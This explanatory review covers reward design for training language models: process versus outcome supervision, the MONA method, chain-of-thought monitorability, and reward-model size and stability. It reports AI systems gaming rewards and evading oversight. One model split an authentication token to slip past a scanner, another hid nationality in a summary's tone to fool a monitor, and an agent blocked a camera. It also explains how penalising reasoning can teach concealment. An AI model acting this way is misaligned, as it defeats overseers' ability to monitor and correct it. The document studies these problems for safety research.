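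Wu and colleagues conclude that rewarding success alone is never the best choice. But it trails the best alternative by only 1.1 to 3.3 points, and with 1,000 test trips a difference of about two points could be chance. They also blame overly dense rewards for the 7B model's losses on other questions, but that model lost accuracy with the success-only reward too. All these rewards judged the finished trip plan, so the study shows how partial credit affects training but doesn't test scoring individual actions.

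The choice of training tasks mattered more than the choice of reward. A 3B model trained only on hard trips succeeded 25.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for one trained on a mix of easy, medium and hard trips. Easier tasks gave the model early successes to learn from, which is much of what step rewards are supposed to provide.

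## Is it safer to reward the reasoning or the result?

Developers may have reasons to reward steps even when doing so does not improve accuracy. If people must approve each step before it is rewarded, a system gains nothing from reaching a good result by means they would reject. The main objection is that scoring written reasoning can change what a model writes without changing what it does, so people who read the reasoning to check on the model learn less from it.

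### The case for supervising the process

Stuhlmüller and Byun made the safety case for rewarding the reasoning in a 2022 essay for Ought, the organisation then building Elicit, an AI research assistant. They distinguish outcome-based systems, which learn from how well their final results score, from process-based systems, which work through understandable steps that people supervise directly.

One example is the question of whether iron supplements would help a particular person. A process-based system might clarify the question, search for studies, check each one for relevance and risk of bias, and combine those that pass. A person can judge each step without knowing whether the supplements would help. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed.

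The safety argument for rewarding the reasoning is that outcome measures don't fully distinguish good results from results that only seem good. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect a capable enough system to eventually tamper with a sensor if that raises the measure more easily than doing the work. For example, a business adviser trained on profits could learn to commit fraud that auditors miss. An adviser trained on a supervisor's judgement of each decision before it is carried out gains nothing from fraud that the supervisor recognises. Supervising the process also works for tasks whose outcomes arrive too late to train on, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over thirty years.

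Uesato et al. and Lightman et al. make versions of this argument for mathematics. Lightman et al. add that safer methods often reduce performance, but step supervision improved it in their experiments.

Ought was less sure that developers would choose process-based systems. Training a whole system on its final results almost always improves any single measure, but gradually makes the separate parts harder to interpret. One reader of the essay doubted that developers would resist this pressure. Another replied that resisting it is in developers' own interest, because a system tuned only to an outcome measure may fail in unfamiliar conditions. DeepSeek's later decision to drop process reward models and train on checked answers fits the first reader's prediction better.

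### What the argument assumes

The argument for rewarding the reasoning works only if the written steps actually produce the result. A model could reach its answer some other way, write acceptable steps, and be rewarded for a method it didn't use. Ought's remedy is to split the work into small tasks that make sense separately and to limit the hidden computation in each. A single language model writing a long chain of thought doesn't divide the work this way.

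Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test of this assumption that Anthropic ran in 2025. The researchers slipped hints into exam questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. But leaving out a hint doesn't prove that the written steps were irrelevant. Zaman and Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that the hint test counted as unfaithful were faithful by other measures.

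The judge also has to be able to assess the steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the first attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them when the program ran, so the scanner didn't detect it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, although nobody would have approved the sequence. OpenAI responded with a monitor that checks the whole sequence.

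Showing a judge the reasoning as well as the actions doesn't always help it catch violations. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. Exame reports that the judge missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain why the judge did worse with the reasoning. The institute warns that models from one family may share blind spots, and other researchers have found settings where reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone didn't. Still, if a plausible explanation can mislead a judge, its scores are a poor basis for rewarding explanations.

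### MONA: approval before the outcome

Even reliable step judgements leave a gap in the argument. Because training also credits a step with the rewards that follow it, one that the judge rates poorly can still pay if it sets up a large reward later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way to close this gap. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The two methods choose actions to maximise different quantities:

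ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's forecast of how much the action will help

The overseer makes the forecast without seeing what the action leads to. Suppose action A earns 0.2 now, including the overseer's approval, and leads to a later reward of 1.0, while action B earns 0.6 now and leads to 0.5. Ordinary training favors A because its total reward is higher, 1.2 to 1.1. MONA counts only the immediate reward, so it favors B. An agent trained with MONA can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

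Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods in three small environments. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but trivial, often all with the same answer. For instance, if every test of a prime-number checker uses a prime, a program that always answers "yes" passes them all. The agent's measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. MONA used the same scores for each step and produced a lower measured reward but better code.

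In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone. It described the same finances neutrally when the applicant was Welsh and as a cause for concern when the applicant was English. The monitor detected almost none of this. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and left everything else unchanged, the ordinarily trained agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change.

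The third environment was a grid on which an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The source of the forecasts mattered a great deal. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision using the summary, and the summary's approval depended on the result. The agent learned to sway the frozen model through the summary's tone, and the hack returned. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out several automatic ways of labelling steps, including *Math-Shepherd*'s sampled continuations. By that standard, much of what developers call process supervision still rewards outcomes.

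### What MONA costs

MONA almost necessarily earns less reward, because it doesn't search for the actions with the highest total. In the first two environments the lost reward came from hacks, so losing it was an improvement. The more serious drawback is that the agent also won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Their language-model environments contained no legitimate strategies like this, so the experiments don't measure how much performance a developer would lose by missing them.

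When the researchers added noise to the overseer's forecasts in the grid world, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, and looking further ahead made the camera trick more likely. Even with a lot of noise, some planning distance still gave good performance without the trick, but a developer would have to find it.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. The programming agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and an agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about a single action. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. They propose the method for future systems whose strategies people can no longer follow, and don't recommend it for current ones.

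### The case against scoring private reasoning

Developers look for misbehaviour by reading a reasoning model's chain of thought, usually with the help of another model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that cheats is more monitorable if it writes in its chain of thought that it intends to.

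Rewarding reasoning for looking good can remove this advantage. Suppose an honest attempt at a task earns 0.6 on average, successful cheating earns 1.0, and a grader subtracts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions cheating.

| Behaviour | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheats and mentions it in the reasoning | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

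Without the penalty, the model has no incentive to hide its cheating, and a monitor can find it. Adding the penalty makes hidden cheating earn the highest reward. The penalty makes honesty the best choice only if the model can't cheat without writing about it, for example because the cheat takes several lines to work out. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2025 in which training against a monitor reinforced misbehaviour that the monitor couldn't detect.

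The condition that protects honesty in this example may become less common. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they control what they write in one. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase control over what models write in one. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers conclude that larger, more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

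Farquhar and colleagues are also concerned about penalties, and compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. But their loan experiment doesn't show that the penalty caused the concealment. In one run they accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. Leaving reasoning unscored therefore removes one incentive to conceal information but doesn't guarantee that the model will reveal it.

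### OpenAI's rule for graders

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines state that automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach models to evade monitoring. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of models inside and outside the company.

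Developers can accidentally break a rule against grading chains of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* recounts that graders saw chains of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found no sign that the mistake had damaged monitorability. This suggests that a limited amount of accidental grading doesn't necessarily make the reasoning useless as evidence, but it doesn't establish how much grading would.

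### How far the two positions conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears when we separate steps that are part of the output from the private reasoning that comes before it. A user who asks for a proof wants its steps, and an agent's actions have effects whatever the model wrote beforehand, so scoring these steps can improve the proof or prevent harm. Private reasoning is useful to an overseer mainly as evidence of how the model reached its decision, and scoring it can make that evidence unreliable without stopping the behaviour.

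MONA's rewards applied to tests, loan summaries and moves on a grid. These were all actions that affected the task, so a developer could use MONA and still hide the chain of thought from graders. OpenAI's guidelines recommend penalising models that exploit their training environments. A grader can do this without seeing the reasoning if the exploit is visible in the model's actions.

The experiments on mathematics fall between the two cases. Uesato et al. and Lightman et al. studied models that wrote their working as the answer, so the same text was both the product and the visible reasoning. A current reasoning model can think at length and then write a tidy solution. A developer who scores only the solution avoids rewarding the thinking directly, but the approved steps may be a reconstruction that the model wrote after finding the answer. This hardly matters for a proof, because its validity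 doesn't depend on how the model found it.

The choice between rewarding the reasoning and rewarding the result matters much more when the reasons for a decision count, as they do in refusing a loan. An acceptable written justification doesn't show that the model decided on those grounds. Ought's argument supports supervising the reasoning here, while the case for monitorability supports leaving it unscored. Separating products from private reasoning doesn't resolve this conflict. Testing behaviour directly can help, as swapping the applicants' nationalities did in the loan experiment.

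Developers can also act on what they read in private reasoning without turning it into a reward, for example by pausing a run to investigate. Hu and colleagues propose still training on attempts that a monitor has flagged, but confining what the model learns from them to a separate set of parameters, which developers later remove. In their experiments, this could prevent even hacks the monitor missed, but they tested only small models and simple monitors.

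The model that split the authentication token had written in its reasoning that it was getting around the scanner. Penalising it for rebuilding a blocked credential would discourage that behaviour, but penalising it for the admission could teach it to leave the admission out.

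## Why can a larger reward model be harder to train stably?

For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports in an appendix that reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, and so better predict labellers' choices on unseen prompts. But their training was less stable, which made them worse starting points for PPO's value function, the network that predicts the reward of an unfinished response. Using them would also have greatly increased the compute needed to train the policies. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward models trained stably over a wide range of learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights, and led to equally strong policies.

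OpenAI gave no loss curves or failure rates with these remarks, so it's hard to tell how serious the instability was. The appendix gives more detail on the 6-billion-parameter model, for which changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. OpenAI also trained models of that size with different random seeds and groups of labellers. It reports how accurately they predicted the choices of labellers seen in training to within 0.4 points, but gives no such figure for 175-billion-parameter models.

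Memory requirements alone could have justified the decision to use the small reward model. For the 1.3-billion-parameter policy, the four networks that PPO keeps in memory total 14.6 billion parameters with the small reward model and value function, and 352.6 billion with the large ones. Using the same reward model throughout also made it easier to compare policies of different sizes.

Overfitting is a separate problem from instability, and OpenAI linked it to repeated data rather than to size. Training on the comparisons more than once quickly made the validation loss worse, and so did shuffling the overlapping pairs from each ranking into one dataset. *RLHF Deciphered*, a 2024 survey by Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, merges the two findings, citing OpenAI as having found that very large reward models can be unstable to train and overfit. But OpenAI thought its largest models could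 reach a lower validation loss, which is, if anything, evidence against larger models overfitting more.

### Four problems called instability

Researchers use "unstable" for at least four problems, which need different evidence and different remedies.

| What is unstable | What goes wrong | Reward models studied |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model training | The loss jumps or diverges, or repeated runs end with different results | 175B, without published measurements |
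| The value function | Bad predictions make PPO credit or blame the wrong tokens | 175B, without published measurements |
| Policy training | The policy writes high-scoring gibberish or loses earlier skills | 7B |
| Verdicts | Harmless rewording reverses which response scores higher | 4B to 8B |

OpenAI's claim covers both the training of the reward model and its use as a value function. The two are connected because an error that doesn't affect ranking can still distort PPO's updates. If the value function's predictions are all 3 points too high, the error cancels in the middle of a response, where PPO subtracts one prediction from the next. At the last token, PPO subtracts the prediction from the actual reward, so the result is 3 points too low, and this error spreads back to earlier tokens. With λ = 0.95, a token 14 places before the last still gets about half of it. The update then discourages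 the endings of responses, even good ones.

Policy training can fail even with a small reward model. In *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, Peng, Song and colleagues at Tencent (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to train a policy with 176 billion. They trace part of the instability to the reward model scoring different kinds of task, such as coding and ordinary questions, on different scales. The Bradley–Terry loss allows this because it only compares responses to the same prompt. A policy trained on both kinds of task may then carry the style of the higher-scoring one into the other. Peng and colleagues did not vary the reward model's size, so their results do not show whether a larger one would have had the same problem.

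### Verdicts that flip under rewording

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines reward models whose ranking of two responses changes when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. The researchers started with pairs that a reward model ranked correctly. They found the five tokens in each response that most affected the scores, then had GPT-4o reword the text at those places without changing its meaning. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping as soon as the worse response scored higher.

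In a second test, they added a warning to the better response, such as a note that it might be harmful, and an endorsement to the worse one. The table shows results on 2,312 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The flip rates count only pairs that the reward model ranked correctly before these additions.

| Reward model | Correct at first | Flipped by paraphrasing | Flipped by added notes |
|---|---|---|---|
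| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |

These are worst-case figures, because the procedure kept searching until it found a wording that flipped the verdict. Ordinary paraphrases would presumably flip fewer. The models that were more accurate on the original pairs also flipped less often, which suggests that many of the flipped pairs were ones the models had scored almost equally. Beaver-7B did barely better than guessing on the original pairs, so many of its correct verdicts were probably luck.

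Some of the rewording may also have changed how a person would judge the response. In one example, someone says they feel better when drunk, and the better response gently suggests other ways to cope with stress. The paraphrase has a breezier tone, opening with "Wow" and calling alcohol the person's "go-to".

The study attributes the flips to features that help predict preferences in the training data but change easily with wording. To find them, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a classifier using these features recognised paraphrased pairs 94.6% of the time, against 50.9% for one using the raw hidden states. The first classifier's accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, so it had partly learned to recognise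 GPT-4o's style.

The 8-billion-parameter model flipped slightly more often than the 4-billion-parameter one, but they came from different model families, and the study did not test any larger models. These results therefore don't show that larger reward models flip more often.

### Why size might matter

OpenAI did not explain in its paper why its largest reward models trained less stably. Several explanations are plausible, but they are inferred from how such networks work.

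One possibility is that scores drift apart without limit. Widening the score gap on a correctly ranked pair always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, so a network that can rank every training pair correctly can keep lowering its training loss by scaling up its scores. Wide gaps are harmful on new pairs, because the network ranks some of them wrongly with high confidence. The table assumes that the network ranks 73% of new pairs correctly and that every pair has the same score gap.

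| Score gap | Loss on training pairs, all correct | Loss on new pairs, 73% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 1.62 |

Giving both responses the same score would produce a loss of 0.69. At a gap of 3, the network's loss on new pairs is already higher than that, although its accuracy has not changed. A larger network can fit more of its training pairs, including mislabelled ones, so it may widen the gap further. But this explains overfitting better than it explains diverging runs. The gradient on a correctly ranked pair shrinks as the gap grows, and a network trained on each pair only once has little chance to memorise it.

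Larger models may also begin training with more widely spread scores. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, so if the initial weights are random and independent, with the same variance at every model size, the spread of the scores grows with the square root of the hidden state's width. GPT-3's hidden state has 12,288 numbers at 175 billion parameters, three times the 4,096 in the version with about 6.7 billion, so the spread would be √3, or about 1.7, times as large. If the weights had a standard deviation of 0.02 and the hidden values were around 1, the scores would have a standard deviation of 1.3 in the smaller model and 2.2 in the larger one.

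If the initial weights were equally large in both models, the larger model would start by making random predictions with more confidence, and its first updates would have to undo them. Developers can avoid this by making the initial weights smaller in wider models. A direct test would change only those weights and compare how often training fails. OpenAI's appendix describes no such test and does not give the variance of the initial weights.

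A learning rate that suits a small model can also be too high for a large one. OpenAI used the Adam optimiser, which changes each weight by an amount close to the learning rate, largely regardless of the gradient's size. If these changes all move a score in the same direction, their combined effect grows in proportion to the model's width. At the learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶ that OpenAI used for its 6-billion-parameter reward model, one update to the final layer could move a score by about 0.04 at a width of 4,096 and by 0.11 at 12,288. Changes in the earlier layers add to this.

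OpenAI chose lower learning rates for its largest models in other parts of the project. When it fine-tuned the models that PPO started from, it used 1.04 × 10⁻⁵ for the 6-billion-parameter model and 2.45 × 10⁻⁶ for the 175-billion-parameter one. But it also used batches of 8 examples for the largest model instead of 32, and smaller batches give noisier updates, which can require a lower learning rate regardless of model size. The 1.3-billion-parameter model had a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, lower than the 6-billion-parameter model's, so the learning rate did not consistently fall as model size increased.

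Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) later provided better evidence in *WorldPM*. They trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. All the models used the same learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, and were trained on each pair only once.

After about 12.6 million pairs, the gradient of the 72-billion-parameter model spiked. Such a spike can be the start of a failed run, but here the loss fell sharply at the same moment and the gradient soon settled. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences, though one event is weak evidence for that. The run shows that a reward model of this size can train successfully at the same learning rate as much smaller ones, but not how often such runs fail.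 Also, 72 billion parameters is less than half the size that OpenAI had trouble training.

A shortage of labels could also make training less stable. InstructGPT's 33,207 training prompts had at most 36 comparisons each, or at most about 1.2 million in total. With 64 prompts per update, one pass took only about 520 updates, which leaves few chances to recover from instability. If OpenAI used the same data at both sizes, there were at least 5,000 parameters per comparison in the smaller reward model and 146,000 in the larger one. Parameter counts overstate the difficulty, because a pretrained network mostly has to adapt what it has already learned. Still, the largest model in *WorldPM* had about 4,800 parameters per comparison, close to the ratio for OpenAI's smaller reward model, so its smooth training is weak evidence about how a huge model would train on few labels.

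Number formats are another possible cause. OpenAI kept a more precise copy of the weights for updates, but otherwise stored weights and intermediate results as 16-bit floating-point numbers, which can't exceed 65,504. A single intermediate value above that limit can spoil an update. Larger networks do more calculations, which gives this more chances to occur, but OpenAI did not report whether it happened.

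### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest precaution against overfitting is to train for a single pass over the data. OpenAI did this at 6 billion parameters and Peng and colleagues at 7 billion, because further passes led to overfitting. Nemotron-Cascade's developers also found that further passes led to overfitting at 72 billion. Since the problem appears at such different sizes, it gives little reason to avoid large reward models in particular. More passes are not always a mistake. When Wang and colleagues later fine-tuned their models on smaller datasets, they ran at least two passes and kept the version with the lowest validation loss.

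Putting all the comparisons from one prompt in the same batch fixed the overfitting caused by overlapping pairs, and it also saves computation. For a ranking of nine, the reward model processes nine responses instead of the 72 in 36 separate pairs. OpenAI found that the change clearly improved validation accuracy, but did not report that it made the 175-billion-parameter models stable.

OpenAI also centred the scores before policy training, adding a constant so that the labellers' own example answers scored zero on average. This gives PPO a sensible zero point, but it cannot make the reward model easier to train, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss. A single constant also cannot correct scores that are too high for coding and too low for questions, the problem Peng and colleagues describe.

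Their solution is to limit the scores during training. They subtract an estimate of the expected reward for each prompt, so that the remaining score, a, measures how much better than expected a response is. They then add two terms to the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(a_preferred − a_rejected) − log σ(m − a_preferred) − log σ(m + a_rejected)

The added terms penalise scores that go far above m or below −m, and the team set m to 2.5. With these terms, the loss has a minimum at a finite gap between the two scores, unlike the ordinary loss. Setting its derivatives to zero gives a_preferred = m/3 and a_rejected = −m/3. For m = 2.5, the gap that minimises the loss on a single pair is about 1.67, which corresponds to 84% confidence in the recorded choice.

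When Peng and colleagues limited score gaps, accuracy on public preference data rose only from 69.25% to 69.43%, while the average mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 4.70 to 3.48 percentage points. They also report steadier policy training, but that system included a second change to stop the policy from forgetting earlier skills. The results support limiting score gaps, but they don't show whether growing gaps caused the trouble at 175 billion parameters.

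Larger batches should make training steadier by averaging out errors in individual labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* increased its batch size from 256 pairs to 10,240, which would cut the random noise in each update by a factor of about six. Final performance did not change, but training used about 35% less compute. The paper also switched from a falling learning rate to a constant one, so the saving may not come from batch size alone. It limited its models to 8 billion parameters because larger ones are costly to train and difficult to deploy, not because of instability.

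*WorldPM* reports that performance kept improving as batches grew from about 2,500 pairs to 40,000. But every run had 256 updates, so the run with the largest batches also used 16 times as much data as the run with the smallest. This test and the paper's learning-rate test used only a 7-billion-parameter model. Learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ gave similar results, much as OpenAI had found at a similar size. Neither team published the same test on its largest model.

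Preference pre-training deals with the shortage of labels by training the reward model first on a large, cheap source of preferences, such as forum votes, and then on a smaller set of careful judgements. Wang and colleagues compared models with and without this first stage. The table shows how often the models picked the correct answer on two tests after fine-tuning on about 7,000 human comparisons.

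| | Code, 7B | Code, 72B | Maths, 7B | Maths, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without preference pre-training | 72.2% | 70.5% | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| With preference pre-training | 73.6% | 78.8% | 71.6% | 77.2% |

The larger model was slightly worse on both tests without pre-training but more than five points better with it. That fits the idea that a big reward model needs more comparisons before its size helps. The pattern is clearest on these two tests, but on the other six tests with objectively correct answers, the larger model was ahead even without pre-training. With 100,000 comparisons, it was ahead on all eight. The benefit of pre-training was also generally smaller for models fine-tuned on 800,000 comparisons, and a few scores fell. These results measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether pre-training makes failed runs less common.

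### GRPO removes the need for a value function

One of OpenAI's objections to a large reward model depends on using PPO, where any trouble in training the reward model carries over to the value function. GRPO replaces the value function with a group average, so the reward model only has to score finished responses.

GRPO also takes less compute, because developers don't have to train a value function of 175 billion parameters to match a reward model of that size. Wang and colleagues used GRPO with reward models that had undergone preference pre-training, and report gains of 4% to 8% on Alibaba's internal tests over the same pipeline without that pre-training. They did not compare GRPO with PPO or test whether a less stable reward model would have done worse.

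The reward model still has to train successfully before GRPO can use it, because subtracting a group average does not correct a bad ranking. Scoring also still takes a lot of compute. With 64 responses per question, as in DeepSeekMath, a reward model with 175 billion parameters would have to score all 64 before the policy could learn from that question.

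## Does a larger or more accurate reward model train a better language model?

A larger reward model usually trains a better language model, provided that the reward models being compared come from the same model family and are trained on the same comparisons. Accuracy on a fixed test set is a less reliable predictor. In several experiments, language models improved more when trained with a reward model that scored lower on such a test. The instability that OpenAI saw at 175 billion parameters concerns the difficulty of training a large reward model, not how well the reward model then trains a language model.

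### Anthropic's test with two sets of reward models

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models at seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. To see how far policies exploited them, they split their human comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then trained a policy against a model from the first half and scored its responses with models from the second half, which didn't influence the training. If both scores rise, the policy has probably improved in ways that don't depend on one set of comparisons, but if only the first model's score rises, the policy is exploiting errors peculiar to that model.

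One experiment trained policies of all seven sizes against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and another trained each policy against a reward model of its own size. The reward model used for training and the separate one used for testing gave similar scores early in training, but the scores later diverged, with the training model's being higher. In the run that the paper describes in most detail, the gap opened after about 150,000 training samples.

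Policies trained against small reward models eventually did badly when scored by a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the second half of the data. Both experiments used the same seven policy sizes, so policy size doesn't explain why small policies did better with the large reward model. Bai and colleagues conclude that larger reward models are more robust, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxies withstand more optimisation.

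Bai and colleagues call the test inconclusive, because reward models trained on the two halves may share errors, as the members of an ensemble often do. A 52-billion-parameter judge may also share more errors with a training model of its own size than with a small one, which would favour the large model. Almost all the comparisons involved responses from 52-billion-parameter language models, so every reward model had been trained on little writing like that of the small policies. The policies were also limited to 32 tokens per response, too few for the long, padded answers that overoptimised policies often produce.

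The paper also gives a formula for how accurately its reward models predicted people's choices about helpfulness:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, ten times as many parameters add 1.6 percentage points and ten times as many comparisons add 3.5. Going from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, a factor of 4,000, adds only about six points, so much of the benefit of size may lie in how the reward model scores unfamiliar responses, which the formula doesn't measure. The formula also fails on other data, such as comparisons of Reddit summaries, where accuracy changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters.

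### From 7 to 72 billion parameters

Newer models show the same pattern. For *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA trained reward models of four sizes from the Qwen2.5-Instruct family and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. The models scored 92.0% at 7 billion parameters, 93.2% at 14 billion, 93.6% at 32 billion and 95.2% at 72 billion, so the largest made about 40% fewer errors than the smallest. NVIDIA also observed that the smaller models' scores depended more on a response's style and less on its overall quality.

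They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of different sizes. They scored the results both with and without an adjustment for style on ArenaHard, where a language model compares answers to difficult requests. The largest reward model led to the best style-adjusted score. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, and its score depended heavily on whether the test adjusted for style. Answer lengths stayed much steadier with the 72-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems was also about 3 points higher with the largest reward model than with the smallest, while results on code differed by less than a point.

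This comparison is good evidence that size helped, because every reward model in it was used to train the same policy. *Nemotron-Cascade*'s evidence about stability is less clear-cut. The developers tried a KL penalty, sequence-level averaging and reward shaping to keep policy training from collapsing. Sequence-level averaging gives each response equal weight in the update, whereas token-level averaging gives long responses more. Reward shaping standardises the scores within a group of responses and passes them through the tanh function, which limits them to between −1 and 1. A response three standard deviations above the group's average then gets 0.995, barely more than the 0.96 for a response two standard deviations above it.

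The table gives the best checkpoint of each run before any collapse.

| Reward model | Techniques | Training step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| 7B | KL penalty, sequence-level averaging | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| 7B | All three | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |
| 72B | All three | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 |
| 72B | None | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 |

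With the small reward model, the techniques extended useful training from 350 steps to 950. The first run already had a KL penalty, so the extension came from the other two techniques. Over the last 400 steps, the ordinary score rose while the adjusted one fell, which suggests that during some of those steps the policy improved its style in ways that weakened its substance. With the large reward model, training was stable without any of the techniques.

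The developers attribute the difference to the quality of the larger reward model's scores, but the two tests used different policies. The 7-billion-parameter reward model trained an older model, AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B. The 72-billion-parameter one trained a newer 8-billion-parameter model that scored about 70 on ArenaHard before this stage. A better starting policy might write fewer of the strange responses that reward models misjudge. Separating the two explanations would require training both policies against both reward models, with and without the techniques.

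Even with the large reward model, policy training often became unstable on requests unlike those in the reward model's own training data, so the developers drew all the requests from that data. They also removed mathematics problems, because leaving them in had lowered an early version's AIME 2025 score by 2 points.

### Smaller reward models that score higher

The choice of base model can matter more than its size. *Nemotron-Cascade* also describes a reward model built on Qwen3-14B, a newer language model trained to reason at length. It scored 46.4% on RewardBench with its reasoning mode on and 91.7% with it off, both below the older 7-billion-parameter model's 92.0%. The paper suggests that Qwen3's training may have concentrated on mathematics and code instead of general human preferences.

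Other projects report similar reversals. *RM-R1*, a paper on reward models that reason before judging, cites InternLM2 and Skywork scalar reward models whose smaller versions scored higher than the larger ones. In *SoliReward*, a study of reward models for generated video, the 14-billion-parameter model produced a smaller score gap between better and worse examples than the 8-billion-parameter model did when the examples were unlike the training data. A reward model can rank every pair correctly by narrow margins, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy, but it can still affect what a policy learns.

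### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

Accuracy measures how often a reward model puts a pair of answers in the right order, but not how far apart it scores them. Suppose a policy writes a good, a fair and a poor answer equally often, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Answer | Gold reward | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Poor | 0 | 0.48 | 0.5 |

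Model X orders all three pairs correctly. Model Y gets one wrong, because it prefers the poor answer to the fair one. In the simplest form of policy training, each answer has an adjustable number (a logit) that sets its probability, and an update changes that number by

learning rate × probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

With a learning rate of 1, one update raises the good answer's logit by 0.007 with model X and by 0.167 with model Y. It raises the average gold reward by 0.002 with X and by 0.030 with Y. Although Y is less accurate, it increases the gold reward more than thirteen times as much because it clearly separates the best answer from the others.

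Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, develop this idea with a quantity they call reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the mean score for that prompt. They take the average over responses the policy is likely to write. It is 0.0003 for model X and 0.17 for model Y. They prove that the time needed to raise the gold reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

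(reward variance)^(−1/3)

if other properties of the training setup stay the same. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. The real time may be much longer.

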